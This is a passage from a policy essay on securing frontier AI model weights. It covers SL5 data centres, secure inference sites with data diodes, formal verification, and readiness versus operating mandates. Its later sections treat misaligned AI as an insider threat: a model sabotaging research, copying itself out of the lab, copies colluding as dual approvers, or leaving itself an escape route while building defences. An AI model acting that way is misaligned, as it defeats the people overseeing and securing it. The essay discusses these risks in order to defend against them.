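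The government would also pay for pilot sites that could run models but not do the main phase of training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them jointly with companies, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. The cost is modest compared with the industry's spending. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, reports that American data centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the secure sites cost $30 billion over three years, that would be at most 5% of the planned investment over the same period.

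Nevo argues that optionality "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". Preparation barely slows researchers' daily work, but it uses money that could buy chips and takes security engineers away from other work, which is why Anthropic postponed part of its secure research environment in May. If preparation took 3% of a lab's computing budget, and progress were proportional to the square root of computing power, research would slow by about 1.5%.

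### How long the preparation takes

Most estimates point to 2028 or 2029. In his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said RAND had suggested that some of the necessary research and development might take as long as five years. He wasn't sure that was right and hoped it would take less time.

Ordinary construction times give a rough minimum for building a secure data centre on an empty site. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to two years for a data centre costing about $3 billion, and two to three years for one costing $10 billion to $30 billion. Neither estimate includes time for shielding or special chips.

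| Source | What the estimate covers | Time needed | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, reporting RAND | Research and development for SL5 | Up to 5 years from early 2024 | By early 2029 |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Readiness for SL5 | Not given | 2028 or 2029 |
| Nevo | National sprint to create the option | 2 to 3 years | December 2028 to December 2029, if it began now |
| Epoch AI | An ordinary but very large data centre | 2 to 3 years | December 2028 to December 2029, if work began now |
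| Dean | Raising weight security from SL3 to SL5 | 12 months | December 2027, if it began now |

The agreement among Nevo, Ladish and the Task Force is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nevo helped write the RAND report that Ladish was describing, and the Task Force uses RAND's security levels. Dean's shorter estimate assumes much more help from the government and AI.

Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. If it does, a lab that is ready in 2028 will be too late for the first model that most needs SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that, without a special effort, AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before labs reach SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart said the infrastructure work had to happen within one to two years and that the effort was probably "about three years late".

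Starting now would still help with later models and with data centres that companies have not finished designing. IAPS found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards, and that some features cannot be added later.

### A secure site for finished models

A smaller facility could be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for sites that would protect trained models at SL5 during inference (running a model to get answers from it). RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but it now thinks a purpose-built inference site could do so with proven technology. The two judgments probably differ partly because the new design covers a much narrower job than running a whole lab.

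The design splits the site into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so a hacker who controls the receiving computer cannot send anything back. The protocols for passing data between the parts are formally verified, meaning they have been mathematically proved to meet their specification. RAND also limits each component to the features it needs, because every extra feature might contain a flaw.

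The security comes with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND says these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, but recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

A finished model can work within those limits fairly easily. Its weights no longer change, and the program that runs them can stay the same for months. Users send in questions and get text back. A page of text is about three kilobytes, and a ten-terabyte model is more than three billion times larger, so the site can limit outgoing data to a rate that is high enough for answers but far too low for the weights.

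During model development, training changes the weights at every step, and researchers constantly change the code. They can't try a new training method at the site if its software is fixed, but if they can change it freely, the proofs about the old software no longer apply. They also need to bring in new data and look closely at failed runs, both of which require more connections and more people.

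Such a site could still support automated research by sending plans to weaker models outside it to carry out, as the draft SL5 standard suggests for its enclaves. The experiments would run at normal speed, but anyone who broke into the outside machines could read the plans and learn the lab's algorithmic secrets.

A model can also be stolen before it reaches the secure site. During training, a lab regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. If the training site has a 50% chance of a theft each year, the chance during a three-month training run is about 16%. Nevo suggests using pilot sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be critical only after training. That would work only if nobody had already stolen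 a copy and the lab deleted or secured every other copy.

### Does AI labour make security cheaper?

Automation reduces some costs by reducing the number of people who need access to secrets. If a lab could cut the group with access to its main secrets from 2,000 to about 100, as Dean expected, vetting and secure desks would cost roughly a twentieth as much. At Dean's starting betrayal rate of 0.5%, a group of 2,000 would contain ten disloyal people on average. A group of 100 would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one, so the lab would still have to monitor its staff.

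AI can also do security work that used to be too expensive. Formal verification of real software has taken experts years, and most developers have never attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. RAND's secure sites depend on formal methods, so cheaper proofs should make the sites cheaper to design and update.

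According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. Ruling out memory errors is valuable because attackers often exploit them. But a program without these errors can still send the weights to someone who should not have them. A lab would need a different proof to rule that out, and would have to extend it to the AI chips, whose manufacturers often keep their low-level software secret.

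Someone also has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software toolkit into a formal language and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but the point holds regardless. If a specification omits a network port, a proof that the system meets the specification gives the lab no information about that port.

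Automated research may produce new code faster than anyone can secure it. A lab with thousands of AI engineers will want them to rewrite the systems that schedule jobs, connect chips and separate users, because faster systems make better use of expensive hardware. It may also buy several kinds of chips in a hurry and need new software for each. Much of this code enforces security, so a mistake could expose the weights. AI agents might also save computing power by sharing machines that human researchers would keep separate, which would make it harder to track who had seen what. On the other hand, a lab could impose more detailed permissions on AI workers than people would tolerate.

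AI workers may themselves be a threat. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. They expect defences against states to help substantially, but left measures aimed specifically at such models for later versions of the standard. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company, Hugging Face. Thiergart does not think anyone can contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and sees strong containment as a way to gain time.

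Requiring two approvals for an action also protects a lab less if both come from copies of the same model. People mostly decide separately whether to betray an employer, but whatever leads one copy to cheat may lead the other to cheat too. A lab could use a different model or a person as the second approver, but a person would bring back the delay that automation was supposed to remove.

Whether automation makes security cheaper overall depends largely on what a lab lets its AI change. If the AI only submits experiments to a system that people and older, more trusted models maintain, the lab gets most of the savings on staff without securing new infrastructure every week, but gives up whatever speed the AI could have gained by rewriting that system. Keeping this option open is a better reason to prepare early than the cost of construction. A lab that leaves security until after it has automated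 its research may have to let its newest and least understood model build the defences to finish them quickly, and if that model were misaligned, it could leave itself a way out.

### The risk of switching on too late

The main objection to preparing security measures as an option is that a lab might not use them until after a theft. The model that most needs protection is also the one that can speed up research most, so the lab will have the strongest reason to delay securing that model. Karnofsky described similar pressure over Anthropic's thresholds, and in *AI 2027* the government acts too late to stop the theft.

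A lab that waits for proof of an attack could lose its lead before it finds any, because it may not notice a theft. In his 2024 talk, Ladish said that most attacks by states go undetected. His evidence was that most targets in leaked National Security Agency records never appear in public reports of break-ins. He expected that someone had already stolen important intellectual property from AI companies.

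Even after a prompt decision to activate protections, the model remains vulnerable until they are complete. If activation takes six months and the yearly chance of theft is 50%, the chance of theft during that period is about 29%. A secure inference site could shorten the period, because moving a ten-terabyte file takes hours. But the lab would have to stop using its less protected copies in the meantime, and any research that needed direct access to the weights would slow down immediately.

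Aschenbrenner warns that a sudden security crackdown would disrupt a lab more than gradual tightening. Preparing secure buildings in advance would prevent only some of that disruption, because researchers who had never worked in them would still have to change their habits all at once.

A mandate could deal with the reluctance by setting the trigger in advance. The government would require every frontier lab to be ready for SL5 now, but to operate at SL5 only after a model passed a certain score on an outside test or used a certain amount of computing power in training. The trigger would inevitably be imprecise. If SL5 slowed research by 20%, switching it on six months too early would lose 1.2 months of progress. Switching it on six months too late would lose about 1.6 months of a six-month lead on average, if a theft would erase the whole lead and SL5 would have cut the yearly risk of theft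 to 5%. If a theft would erase only half the lead, the average loss would be about 0.8 months. Triggering SL5 too early is therefore the safer mistake for a model that can automate research, but probably not for an ordinary product.

Sabotage is another reason to favor an early trigger. Thiergart argued that if China drew level, each side would have more reason to damage the other's models. Once AI research was accelerating quickly, a lab that lost weeks to sabotage might never catch up. So even if a government stopped worrying about theft because the American lead had disappeared, it could still need SL5.

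### What a readiness mandate would cost

A readiness mandate would require a lab to be able to reach SL5 within a set time, while an operating mandate would require the lab to work under SL5. Both involve the same buildings, chips and vetting, so they differ only after those are in place.

For example, consider the two years after a lab becomes ready to activate SL5, and suppose a model that can automate research arrives after 18 months. Assume that staying ready slows research by 1.5%, and that working under SL5 slows it by a further 20%. Assume also that the yearly chance of theft is 50% without SL5 and 5% with it, and that activation takes six months and gives no protection until it is complete.

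| Rule | Progress lost over two years | Chance of theft in the first 18 months | Chance of theft in the last 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness, with activation starting when the model arrives | 0.4 months | 65% | 29% |
| Readiness, with activation starting six months earlier | 1.5 months | 65% | 2.5% |
| SL5 operation throughout | 5.1 months | 7% | 2.5% |

With an early trigger, readiness protects the important model as well as an operating mandate does and loses less than a third as much progress. However, it leaves a high chance that someone steals an earlier model. That risk may be acceptable if the earlier models soon go out of date, but a thief who took algorithmic secrets during those 18 months could keep using them. Readiness alone is therefore easier to justify for protecting weights than for protecting secrets.

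The rule could become much more expensive if it held up construction. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its total value. If the loss is proportional to the delay, a security review that delayed opening by three months would cost about $125 million. A permit that arrived three months sooner would save the owner about as much, so faster permitting could offset the expense. Thiergart proposed similar incentives in 2025, including cheaper power and exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a given security level.

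The law would also need a standard for labs to build to. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used security standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from NIST, the US standards agency, analyzes threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. The SL5 draft is more demanding, but Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it significantly. A lab that built to it today might find in two years that it had paid for the wrong features.

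IAPS recommends developing a standard in phases, beginning with current best practice and working up to protection against the most capable states. A readiness mandate could also be phased, starting with things that are hard to add later and unlikely to change, such as solid walls, space for shielding and separate cabling for an isolated network. The regulator could leave disputed questions, such as whether encrypted links between sites are safe enough, until there is better evidence.

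Companies have little reason to pay for readiness without a rule or a subsidy. Nevo notes that companies suffer only part of the harm from a compromised system. For instance, a foreign state could plant a hidden flaw for use in a future war without hurting the company's profits in peacetime. A lab that expected never to activate SL5 might also build the cheapest site that would pass inspection.

Unannounced drills would make that harder. An inspector could require a lab to move a model into its secure site and have one team do its normal research there for a week. If the team had 50 of the lab's 1,000 researchers, the lab would lose only about 0.4% of its research time to four drills a year, even if the team got nothing done. The inspector could also record how much each drill slowed the team, and after several drills the government could base the trigger on a measured slowdown instead of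 an assumed 20%.
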